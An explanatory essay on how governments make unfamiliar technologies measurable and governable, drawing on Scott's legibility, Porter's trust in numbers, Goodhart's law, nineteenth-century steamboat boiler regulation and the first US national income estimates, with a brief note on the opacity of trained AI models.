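# How governments come to understand unfamiliar technologies, from steam boilers to advanced AI

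## What it means for a government to understand a technology

A government understands a technology well enough to regulate it when its officials can say how much of it exists, compare one instance with another, and pick out the instances that call for action. For a new technology, somebody must first decide what to count, choose a quantity to measure, build an instrument or a form that yields it, and get the owners to hand over the readings. Until then, an official deciding whether to license, tax or ban the technology must rely mostly on inventors' claims, reports of accidents, and categories made for earlier technologies, which tend to fit badly. In *Socializing Data*, the economist Diane Coyle (2022) quotes the statistician Alain Desrosières's explanation that innovators combine resources in unexpected ways, and statisticians do not know what to do with the result. Officials have been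 in this position with steam boilers, national economies, medicines, nuclear tests, financial derivatives, diesel exhaust and, most recently, advanced AI.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains the problem with waiting for better information. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once it is in wide use, the effects are plain, but so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. A good early measure helps supply the missing information, though it does not directly prevent entrenchment. Measurement is also subject to the dilemma, because officials can check an instrument properly only against many cases, which exist only after a technology has spread.

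### Forests and fields

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the condition in which an outside authority can see, count and compare something well enough to act on it. An outside authority needs legibility because it lacks local knowledge. Villagers know without a map who holds the meadow by the river and what its fodder is worth. Scott made the same point about names in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, an essay for Cato Unbound (2010), writing that local names suit people who know the place, while official names guide a "stranger" who has to identify people and places in many localities.

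His main example is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800, as wood grew scarce. Earlier foresters had divided a forest into equal-sized plots, one for each year a tree takes to mature, and cut one plot a year. The plots held different amounts of good timber, so the crown could not plan its income. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had his assistants count the trees in a surveyed sample plot. They walked side by side with boxes of colour-coded nails, one colour for each of five tree sizes, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave the count in each size class. Mathematicians then used the geometry of a cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree (the *Normalbaum*) of each class contained, and checked their answers against real trees. Foresters could use the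 resulting tables to estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest.

The tables covered only commercial wood. They left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the twigs they burned, the bark they used in medicines and tanning, and the undergrowth, insects and birds. This made sense for a crown that wanted revenue. But foresters then planted forests to match the tables. They planted a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows, and cleared the underbrush. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, but peasants lost the grazing, food and materials that the old mixed forest had supplied.

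The second planting grew worse. Scott quotes an account that puts the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Part of the reason seems to be that the first generation had lived off soil that the old forest had built up. Clearing away dead wood and litter had thinned that soil, and stands of a single age and species were vulnerable to storms and pests. The account describes the causes as complex and its own explanation as simplified. Yet the foresters' numbers were good. An inspector who compared the tables with the timber in year sixty would have found nothing wrong. The error was in what the tables treated as constant, and it took about a century to show up clearly.

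Scott's other main example is the cadastral map, a survey of all landholdings in which each numbered plot corresponds to an owner who owes the tax on it. Such maps are meant to be uniform, so for a Dutch land tax of 1807, all surveyors had to use the same measurements, submit their instruments to periodic inspection and draw at a scale of 1:2,880. Many rural property arrangements did not fit on such a map. On the large Norwegian farm, or *gard*, each household owned a share of the farm's value rather than any particular field. Scott also describes a hypothetical village, based on Southeast Asian practices, in which the trunk of a fallen tree belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. States mostly solved the problem by imposing individual ownership, which made landholding fit the map.

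This is why the political theorist Jacob T. Levy (2010) stresses that Scott's planners actively reshape society until they can know it. They often learn as much as their administrative purposes require, but not always. After the Russian land reforms of the early twentieth century, some peasants registered consolidated farms on paper but went on working their scattered strips as before. When the tsar's government requisitioned grain and draft animals in the First World War, nobody knew what a reasonable levy was, and some farmers were ruined while others hoarded.

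### Why officials accept fixed numbers

Scott explains what a central authority gains from standard measures, but says less about why experienced officials who like using their own judgement would submit to them. The historian Theodore M. Porter took up that question in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials turn to standard numbers when outsiders distrust them and are strong enough to challenge their discretion.

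Porter's longest example is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The engineers had firm views on which waterways suited a dam or a canal, and they negotiated the remaining choices with congressmen who wanted projects for their districts. An act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before it could build any flood-control project. Spending on water projects grew enormously in the same years, and so did the opposition. Porter (1996) recounts in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that electric utilities and railroads sent representatives to the hearings to ask how the Corps had sampled, what freight it expected on a waterway and which interest rate it had assumed. They rarely won, but they made it hard for the Corps to defend a project by asking people to trust its engineers.

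A presidential directive said that the choice of agency to build a large dam on the Kings River in California would depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, computed these benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. The government adopted uniform methods, and brought in academic economists to apply them, largely to prevent another such fight.

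Groups whose members trust one another can do without much of this. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on a nuanced knowledge of each other's reliability. American accountants in the 1920s and 1930s wanted similar freedom. Their leaders argued that figures mislead without expert interpretation, but they largely lost to regulators who wanted standard categories. If Porter is right, officials choose a measure partly because it holds up under hostile questioning. That is useful, but it doesn't make the measure accurate, and the accountants may well have been right about what the standard figures concealed.

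### From category to revision

Turning an unfamiliar thing into something officials can govern takes seven steps. The German forests went through all of them.

| Step | What officials have to settle | In the German forests |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What counts as one of the things they govern | Trees with saleable wood, in five sizes |
| Unit | Which quantity expresses the property they care about | Volume of wood |
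| Instrument | How to get that quantity from a real case | Coloured nails, then tables by size and age |
| Data | Where the readings come from | Counts on a surveyed sample plot |
| Calibration | Whether the instrument agrees with cases whose true value they know | Calculated volumes against the wood in sample trees |
| Rule | What must happen at a given reading | Cut the largest volume the forest can supply steadily |
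| Revision | What to change when the measure misleads | Nest boxes, ant colonies and spiders to repair the spruce forest |

The order is logical, but real governments do not keep to it. In 1936 Congress wrote a rule whose threshold (the measured value at which a legal duty begins) was a ratio of benefits to costs above one. This was years before anyone had agreed on how to compute benefits. Governments can also revise their approach without revising the step that needs it. The German foresters brought back birds, ants and spiders but kept planting a single species, so they left unchanged the category and the unit that had misled them.

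### How measures go wrong

Anyone who has picked a restaurant from a map on a phone has met most of the difficulties a government faces in understanding a technology. The star rating is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the diner cares about, which is the cooking. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures, and a rating that rises because the dishes photograph well has less of it. The reporting perimeter separates those who must give an authority data, such as a restaurant answering a health inspector's questions, from those who need not, such as a person cooking dinner for friends. Gaming means improving the measured number without improving the thing it stands for. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) mentions businesses that have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to do better in the search results of mapping apps.

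People gamed France's tax on doors and windows, which dated from the Directory of the 1790s and lasted until 1917. Openings were a clever proxy for the size of a house because the assessor could count them from the street. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its money by charging more per opening, so its receipts did not reflect the larger harm. Scott writes that the tax damaged the health of rural people for more than a century. Authorities can also game their own figures. During the Covid pandemic, Porter notes, President Trump realised that he could lower the measured number of cases by testing less.

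The general statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. In a discussion of monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once officials use it to control something. He regarded this as a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The best-known version, quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

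Goodhart's law is broader than Strathern's wording, which makes it sound like a law about cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which trying to improve a metric stops helping or starts to do harm. Suppose a ministry notices that births and wedding ring sales rise together, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The correlation breaks down even though nobody has gamed the metric, because the ministry mistook something that accompanies births for a cause of them.

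### What local people know, and who can check them

Scott's own warning extends beyond bad targets to the loss of *mētis*, a Greek word he uses for knowledge that people acquire only through practice. He thinks every formal scheme depends on it. His evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly. Officials who mistake their simplified picture for the whole, and who have the power to enforce it, can destroy practices that the picture omits and the scheme needs. In his account, the worst catastrophes required simplification combined with an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He considers simplification by itself an ordinary tool of government, as vital to welfare and freedom as it is to a despot.

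The reply to the warning is that without common measures nobody can hold officials to account. An engineer who says that in his judgement the river needs a dam gives his critics nothing to check. Once the Corps had claimed that its decisions rested on a calculation, opponents could demand to see it. Being invisible to the state does not set people free either. The economist Brad DeLong, answering Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of Flavius Apion, a landlord under the emperor Justinian. Apion's armed men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor worried about such private forces but could do little about them, not least because Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy.

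The reply seems stronger for new technologies than for villages. The people with local knowledge in Scott's book are mostly peasants, who stand to lose from the official scheme. With a technology, they are usually the firms that make and run it, so an official who defers to local knowledge is deferring to the firms being regulated. Ignoring those firms is no better, since they know about failures and workarounds that official forms don't cover. The official needs their knowledge in a format that someone else can check.

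All this assumes that makers know how their product behaves, but the makers of a trained AI model know less than one might expect. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. In a language model, the input is text. The program converts it to numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Rather than choosing the weights themselves, engineers typically start with random values and run a training procedure on an enormous body of text. The procedure repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training then favours the kinds of answer that people or automatic checks score highly. The designers can print out every weight, but they lack a way to translate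 weights into behaviour, because each weight takes part in many computations and each behaviour depends on many weights. In ordinary software, a programmer might find the line that makes the program refuse a request, but nobody can do this with a trained model. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, have explained parts of some behaviours. For the rest, developers run the model and observe how it behaves on the inputs they try.

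### How far a few cases can be trusted

A handful of histories cannot show how often governments succeed in understanding a new technology. Historians can reconstruct a case in detail when it left extensive records, and those come from explosions, lawsuits, wars and official inquiries. A technology leaves few records if officials measured it adequately at the first attempt, or if no office ever noticed its harms. Because both kinds of case are missing, the well-documented ones are far from a random sample, and it is hard to say whether they make governments look better or worse at understanding technology than they are.

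Scott's book has the same limitation. He set out to explain fiascos, and he concedes that anyone who has made a new pair of lenses is tempted to look at everything through them. A historian who started with land registries that settled disputes cheaply for two centuries would have drawn different lessons from the same kind of map.

Cases are better evidence about mechanisms than about frequency. The French window tax shows that people will rebuild their houses to lower a proxy they are taxed on, and it gives a fair idea of how and why. It doesn't show what share of proxies people manipulate this way. Agreement among the cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever selects them is looking for instructive ones, and a case that breaks the pattern deserves more attention than another that fits.

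## Steam boilers and the first federal safety research, 1816 to 1852

Steamboat boilers were the first technology whose dangers the United States government paid scientists to study, and the first whose safety it regulated by law. On the Ohio and the Mississippi, a typical boiler was a riveted iron cylinder about 32 feet long with a fire at one end. Iron tubes called flues carried the hot gases through the water, and steam gathered in the space above. Boats there needed engines powerful enough for swift currents but light enough for shallow water, so builders raised the steam pressure. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) gives 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi) for the older eastern engines and 50 to 125 psi for the early western ones, rising above 200 psi by the mid-1850s.

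The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* blew out near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 elsewhere in the country over the next three decades.

### Theories without data

People disagreed about why boilers burst. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Witnesses had reported a blue flame just before the blast. Others thought that when the water ran low and the flues grew red hot, fresh water flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Western boatmen commonly thought that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler, which implied that a gradual rise was harmless. A few people blamed lightning. William Redfield, a steamboat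 agent, thought that boilers were too weak for the steam they carried, and that owners needed stronger ones and qualified engineers to run them.

The choice between these theories mattered because each called for a different instrument. An engineer who feared low water needed a good water gauge, one who feared pressure needed a pressure gauge, and one who feared hot metal needed a thermometer.

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on the causes of such accidents, and he hired two investigators, one for the Atlantic coast and one for the Mississippi valley. Boat owners and officers refused to help them. They argued that explosions were a private matter, and they suspected that questions would lead to restrictions. Charles Kinsey, a customs surveyor, tried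 repeatedly in 1831 to collect engine data from a steamboat in New York harbour, and each time the captain was absent or indisposed. The Treasury also sent printed questionnaires, but many came back incomplete. No law required anyone to answer the investigators or the questionnaires.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The Franklin Institute, founded in Philadelphia in 1824 to bring science to manufacturers and mechanics, had meanwhile set up a committee on explosions. The institute had just spent its donors' money on waterpower experiments, so the committee could afford only to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper in August 1830 and offered to pay for more work. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500. Historians usually count this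 funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Bache's team built a small boiler from a glass cylinder, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends, thermometers and a water gauge. They could see the true water level and compare it with the gauge. Engineers on the rivers judged the level by opening taps at different heights in the boiler and seeing whether water or steam came out. The team concluded that these taps were inadequate. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that foaming water could make the reading wrong by four to six inches. Since a steamboat boiler typically carried only an inch of water above its flues, a careful engineer could read a safe level while the flues were uncovered.

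The injected-water experiments tested the flashing theory. The team let water into a boiler full of very hot, "unsaturated" steam, which could still take up more water vapour. The more water they injected, the further the pressure fell, because the water absorbed heat from the steam. They also showed that water does not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, which refuted the hydrogen theory. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes at length the historian John G. Burke's account of these results in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Burke's summary covers only water meeting hot steam. Invention & Technology extends it to water meeting hot metal, which the chemist Walter Johnson investigated in separate experiments, so the refutation is more secure for steam than for metal. Either way, low water remained dangerous,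 because metal without water over it overheats and weakens.

French law required steamboats to carry plugs of a fusible alloy, a metal mixture meant to melt at a chosen temperature and so release steam or set off an alarm. The team found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy. This changed its melting point, which people had assumed was fixed, and made the plug a less reliable safeguard. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure.

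The team tested whether only a sudden rise in pressure was dangerous by taking boilers to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and raising the pressure gradually until the boilers burst. A slow rise was as destructive as a fast one. This was probably the most useful result for a working engineer, since it removed the excuse for letting pressure build up slowly.

Johnson also led a subcommittee that built a machine to measure how much force iron and copper could bear at high temperatures, which nobody in America had done before. The tests supplied measurements that Redfield's view had lacked, though they didn't overturn any particular theory of explosions. A builder who knows the strength of a plate at working temperature can calculate what pressure a boiler of a given size should withstand. Before these tests, builders had to rely largely on custom and the look of the metal, but the Senate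 committee heard that two plates of equal thickness and similar appearance could differ in strength by a factor of seven or eight.

The Institute submitted its report on explosions to the House in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for those who ignored them. The findings spread slowly. The Institute's journal published them, but the separate report had a print run of only 500 copies and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1840 even the Senate committee still attributed many western explosions to foam that turned instantly to steam on entering overheated vapour, which was roughly the explanation that the injected-water experiments had ruled out.

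### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress showed little interest in the report until the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. Estimates of the death toll range from 81 to more than 180. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives the lowest figure, citing a steamboat directory of 1856. The Senate committee gave 120, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies the highest figure. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and the House followed after the explosion.

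Under the resulting Act, local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. The law did not say what he should look for. A strict inspector therefore annoyed the people who paid him and had no standard to cite in his defence. The Senate committee reported that some inspectors issued certificates without going aboard, on the captain's word that everything was in order. The law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal.

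The 1838 Act relied more on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed crew members to manslaughter charges. But few victims sued, partly because steamboat owners often had too little money to pay damages. The committee also doubted that self-interest would keep owners careful, because they left their boats to agents whom they judged by profits, and insurance covered much of their loss.

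In 1852 Congress passed an Act replacing the arrangement for passenger boats. The Act's main new tool was the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills a boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the pressure exceeds any the boiler should meet in service. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. Decades earlier, a Philadelphia committee had recommended testing boilers like gun barrels, and the 1840 Senate report called water pressure the only practicable way to find hidden defects.

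| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Appointees of local federal judges | A federal Steamboat Inspection Service under the Treasury |
| Who paid them | The boat's owner, $5 per inspection | The government |
| Examination of boilers | Twice a year, with no criteria | Yearly, with water at 1.5 times the working pressure |
| Pressure limit | Left to the engineer | 110 psi |
| Engineers | Open to manslaughter charges | Needed a federal licence |
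| After an explosion | Law presumed negligence | Law dropped the presumption |

The 1852 Act also required locked safety valves, an adequate water supply, and iron plate stamped according to its quality. Western owners supported much of the Act, including the licensing of engineers and the shift of inspection costs to the government.

The pressure limit is less certain than the table suggests. Langlois and colleagues give 110 psi, but Bernhardt gives 150. He adds that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. If the limit was 110, the test went no higher than 165 psi, below the pressure many boilers carried every day. The test could still have caught the weakest boilers, but it would not have shown that the others were safe at the pressures engineers used.

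### Explosions per mile travelled

Officials in these years counted explosions and deaths but could not say whether steamboats were becoming more dangerous, because nobody had figures for how much people travelled. By 1994, when Langlois and colleagues wrote their draft, other economic historians had estimated the miles travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. Denault had also corrected the list of explosions, which earlier writers had taken from newspapers and government reports, by checking it against directories of lost steamboats. Dividing explosions by person-miles gave a rate for every year from 1825 to 1860.

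Grouping their yearly figures makes the pattern easier to see. The counts below come from multiplying each year's rate by its mileage. The draft mistakenly repeats the 1828 mileage for 1830, so the calculation for that year uses the mileage implied by the published rate.

| Years | Explosions | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 32 | 0.6 | 54 |
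| 1831–1838 | 63 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 11.0 | 8 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 20.8 | 2 |

The rate had fallen by more than half before the first Act could have had any effect. This weakens the account in Burke's 1966 article, which described an unregulated system that failed until enlightened federal regulation replaced it. His impression is understandable. Newspapers reported explosions but not safe journeys, and travel grew so fast that the number of explosions stayed high even as each journey became safer.

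Langlois and colleagues then asked whether either law had pushed the rate below its existing trend. They ran a regression on the logarithm of the explosion rate, allowing for a steady change over time, the average age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They also included a variable equal to zero up to 1852 and one from 1853 onwards, whose coefficient measures the drop that the other factors don't explain. The coefficient was -1.049. Because the regression uses logarithms, this means the rate was e to the power -1.049, or about 0.35, times what it would otherwise have been, which is about 65 percent fewer explosions for the same amount of travel. The coefficient for deaths was -1.755, a fall of about 83 percent.

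A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant, and they did not print the results. The rate was already dropping quickly, so the fall from 21 to 10 in the table need not be due to the Act, and inspectors who certified boats without seeing them are unlikely to have made much difference. The finding of no effect seems right, but it is less certain than the draft suggests.

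The 1852 result held up under several checks. With the break moved to 1848 or 1850, the effect was not significant, and with it moved to 1854 or 1856, the effect was weaker. A Chow test, which checks whether one equation can describe the years before and after a change, also supported the result. The calculation seems to subtract where the formula calls for addition. Correcting this lowers the test statistic from 5.31 to about 3.9, still above the critical value of 2.71.

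Even so, the estimate rests on eight years and 47 explosions, and boiler equipment was also changing. Until about 1850, the pump that fed a boiler usually ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. At landings, the fire kept burning while the water level fell, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks. An independently driven pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", solved this problem. It spread in the years just before the Act, as did glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends. A variable that switches on in 1853 cannot separate the effects of these improvements from those of the law. A comparison with freight boats, which remained under the 1838 system for many years, might have separated them, but the draft doesn't include one.

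The apparent effect also shrank. Langlois and colleagues used the trend from before the law to project what the rate would have been without it. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860. One explanation is that the Act forced owners to make improvements they would have made a few years later anyway.

### Research or regulation

Despite their 1852 result, Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their argument depends on how widely the findings circulated. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report on explosions, which included long extracts from the Institute's work, and they treat that year as a turning point in public understanding.

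Most of the decline in the explosion rate came before 1849, when few people on the rivers had seen the research, so the research probably doesn't explain it. If the 1849 report had changed practice at once, the rate should also have shifted around 1850, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant break there. The historian Louis Hunter, whom they also quote, gave a better explanation. He credited anonymous craftsmen and shop foremen with a long series of small improvements, such as machining a shaft more precisely or making a boiler quicker to clean.

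The report could have had a delayed effect. The average boat was only a little over three years old, so boats with better-designed boilers would have replaced much of the fleet by about 1853, when the law took effect. But some engineers did not read what was written about explosions. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who saw the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850, wrote that its engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions that day, saying he understood his business.

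Bernhardt reports that Denault, in his 1993 thesis, could not show that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and gave most of the credit to the spread of knowledge about the strength of boiler materials. But a study Denault co-wrote a year later found a large fall in deaths after 1852. The later result looks like the better evidence for a sharp drop. The evidence that research was the larger influence is weak, but that result does not rule out research as part of the cause. Knowledge of materials helped owners build boilers that could pass a test, and the test gave them a reason to use that knowledge.

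### The engineers and the safety guard

Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, wrote the pamphlet that the *Knoxville*'s engineer declined. Evans was selling a device called the safety guard, which grew out of the Institute's work on fusible alloys. When the boiler grew too hot, an alloy melted and triggered an alarm. Bernhardt argues that Bache considered the ordinary safety valve defective because it responded to pressure, and wanted an instrument that responded to heat, which he saw as the underlying cause of explosions. Evans spent almost twenty years refining one with Bache's guidance.

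Treasury officials read a technical provision of the 1852 Act as a reason to promote the guard, though the Act did not name it, and by 1855 they had put it on hundreds of boats. They wanted a device that worked by itself because they didn't trust the engineers, many of whom had served apprenticeships of only a few months. Critics accused the engineers of drinking and neglect.

The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They had an interest in saying so, since the guards took away control of their machinery, but they also had local knowledge that the Treasury lacked. A boat that lost power in a swift current could hit rocks or another boat, and engineers sometimes needed a burst of dangerously high pressure to avoid a collision, so they had long made a habit of disabling safety valves. They also complained that the alloy was unreliable. The Treasury defended it in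 public but paid a chemist, James Booth, to work on the formula from 1854. Bernhardt judges that the guards apparently did not work well.

Officials tried to enforce the use of the guard, and in 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer in federal court for interfering with one. By then engineers openly opposed the device, and the Treasury was badly placed to overcome their opposition because it had recruited many of its inspectors from the engineers' own associations. Around the start of the Civil War, these inspectors quietly stopped requiring the guard, and engineers went on watching the steam gauge, the water gauge and the safety valve.

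## National income and unemployment statistics, 1921 to 1945

The United States government published thousands of economic figures in 1930, but it had no current estimate of the size of the economy. Railways reported their traffic and accounts to the Interstate Commerce Commission, banks reported to the Federal Reserve, and trade associations counted their members' output of steel and other goods. The Commerce Department collected many of these figures in a monthly journal, the Survey of Current Business. According to *The Origins of the Survey of Current Business*, by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the journal covered 2,000 data series by July 1931, from 49 federal agencies and 160 trade associations and private firms.

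Herbert Hoover had started the journal in July 1921, as Commerce Secretary, to steady the economy. He believed that firms laid off workers when they had produced more than they could sell, and that prompt figures on output and inventories would let them cut production in time. In December 1929, weeks after the stock market crash, the journal's editor conceded that it might be too early to say that business data had entirely eliminated the business cycle.

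Officials could not combine these series into a total. Nobody can add tons of freight to bank deposits, and adding up every firm's sales counts the same steel twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car. Doctors, shopkeepers and domestic servants hardly appeared in the series. Officials could see that freight and steel output had dropped, but not how much income the country had lost or who had lost it. The government had tried to estimate the total before, in the Federal Trade Commission's *National Wealth and Income* (1926), which responded to a 1923 Senate resolution. Congress provided no money to continue the work, and Kane (2012) notes in *Measures and Motivations* that the Commission never published another set of estimates.

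### Borrowing a method

Private researchers had kept going. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body despite its name, grew out of an argument about how much of the national income went to workers. In 1915 the socialist Scott Nearing put labour's share near half. Another socialist, Nahum Stone, showed that Nearing had left out groups such as farm labourers, and put the share nearer 70 percent. *Off to a Good Start* (Rockoff, 2020) recounts that the correction impressed Malcolm Rorty, a conservative business economist, who invited Stone to lunch. They proposed an institute whose figures people of any politics could accept, and the Bureau opened in 1920 with money from foundations.

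The Bureau's first study, published in 1921, estimated national income for 1909 to 1919 in two ways, from the value of products and from the incomes people received. The two totals were close. Some of the data were poor, and NBER's *Size of the National Income* acknowledges that nobody had taken a census of most hand trades since 1899. Willford King continued the estimates through the 1920s. By 1932 the Bureau's directors doubted the quality of his work and asked a younger economist, Simon Kuznets, to review it.

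In June 1932 the Senate passed Resolution 220, which required the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. Its sponsor, Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin, wanted much more federal spending against the Depression and needed figures to guide it. The Department had access to the data, but nobody on its staff knew how to turn them into a national total, so it borrowed Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research. He started in January 1933 and a year later delivered a report that also covered 1932.

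The Department would probably have taken much longer without the Bureau. But the Bureau had close ties to the government. Two of its founders, Edwin Gay and Wesley Mitchell, had run a federal clearing house for statistics during the First World War, and President Wilson's decision to let it close in 1919 gave them another reason to start a private institute. Hoover commissioned studies from the Bureau throughout the 1920s, and many of its raw figures came from federal censuses and tax returns. The Bureau's main contribution was to keep a group of specialists at work in years when the government was unwilling to pay for one.

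Kuznets's team built up the total industry by industry, adding wages, salaries, interest, dividends and the money owners took out of their businesses. The team used the censuses of farms, mines and factories, special tabulations of corporate tax returns, railway accounts, unpublished figures from Ohio, and questionnaires to doctors, dentists and engineers. Robert Nathan, a former student of Kuznets who worked on the report, remembered finding a survey in one place and a master's thesis in another. Nobody knew how much farmers withdrew to live on, so the team assumed the amount equalled a wage for their own and their families' labour. Kuznets admitted in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) that some estimates for single industries were "at best only well-considered guesses".

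### Three routes to one total

National income is the value of what a country produces in a year, minus the materials and equipment it uses up in the process. A statistician can calculate it by adding up production, incomes or spending. For example, an economy might have three firms and no machinery that wears out. A farm sells all its wheat to a mill for $100, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $180, and the bakery sells bread to households for $300.

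| Firm | Sales | Materials bought | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Mill | $180 | $100 | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| Bakery | $300 | $180 | $120 | $90 | $30 |
| Total | $580 | $280 | $300 | $220 | $80 |

Production, measured as the value each firm adds to its materials, comes to $300. Wages and profits together also come to $300, and so does household spending on bread. (Total sales of $580 overstate production because they count the wheat three times.) The three totals agree by definition, since profit is whatever a firm has left after paying for materials and wages. If some bread goes unsold, the accountant counts it as the bakery's own spending on stock.

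This identity lets statisticians check for mistakes by estimating production, incomes and spending from separate records. Any gap between the totals must come from an error in at least one of them. The Bureau had used such a check in 1921, but the 1934 report, as Kane points out, relied on income data alone, so it had no second total for comparison.

Kuznets published figures for both "income produced", the whole net product, and "income paid out", the amount that reached people. If the three firms above keep $20 of their profits, income produced is still $300 but income paid out is $280. In a slump, income paid out can be the larger figure, because firms may pay out more than their net product and make a loss.

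### How far income fell

The report gave both figures in current dollars. In *National Income, 1929-1932*, a summary for the Bureau, Kuznets (1934) made rough comparisons with the price indexes of the time to allow for falling prices.

| | 1929 | 1932 | Fall in money terms | Rough fall after allowing for prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | $81.1 billion | $48.9 billion | 40% | 25% |
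| Income produced | $83.0 billion | $39.4 billion | 53% | 30–40% |

The first adjustment was for price changes. Income paid out in 1932 was 60.3 percent of its 1929 level, and the cost of living was 80.4 percent of its 1929 level. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 75 percent, so people's incomes bought about a quarter less. However, the cost-of-living index covered only urban wage earners, and its weights came from a survey taken fifteen years earlier. For income produced, the most suitable index available was wholesale prices, which had dropped to 68 percent of their 1929 level. Adjusting by that index gives a fall of 30 percent. Wholesale prices had probably fallen further than prices in general, so the actual loss was probably larger, which is why Kuznets gave a range.

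Income produced is the less reliable of the two measures. By 1932 it included business losses of $9.5 billion, which ordinary accounting rules may have exaggerated. Firms valued their inventories at the lower of cost or market price, so falling prices alone could create a paper loss.

The breakdown by type of income was as new as the total, and a senator could not have worked it out from freight and steel figures. In the basic industries where the team could separate wages from salaries, wages fell 60 percent and salaries 41 percent. Property income across the whole economy fell only 30 percent.

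President Roosevelt soon used the estimates in his re-election campaign. At the Pittsburgh baseball ground in October 1936, he said that national income had dropped from $81 billion to $38 billion in the four years before he took office, and would be well over $60 billion in 1936. Rockoff judges the numbers accurate by the estimates then available. But they were not adjusted for changes in prices, so a listener who took the drop as a measure of lost output would have thought the collapse much deeper than it was.

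### What to leave out

Any such total depends on which work the statistician counts as part of the economy. Suppose the families in the three-firm example stop buying bread and instead buy the flour for $180 and bake at home. They eat the same loaves, but measured income drops from $300 to $180 because nobody pays for the baking. If the statistician counted home baking at the bakery's price, the total would stay at $300.

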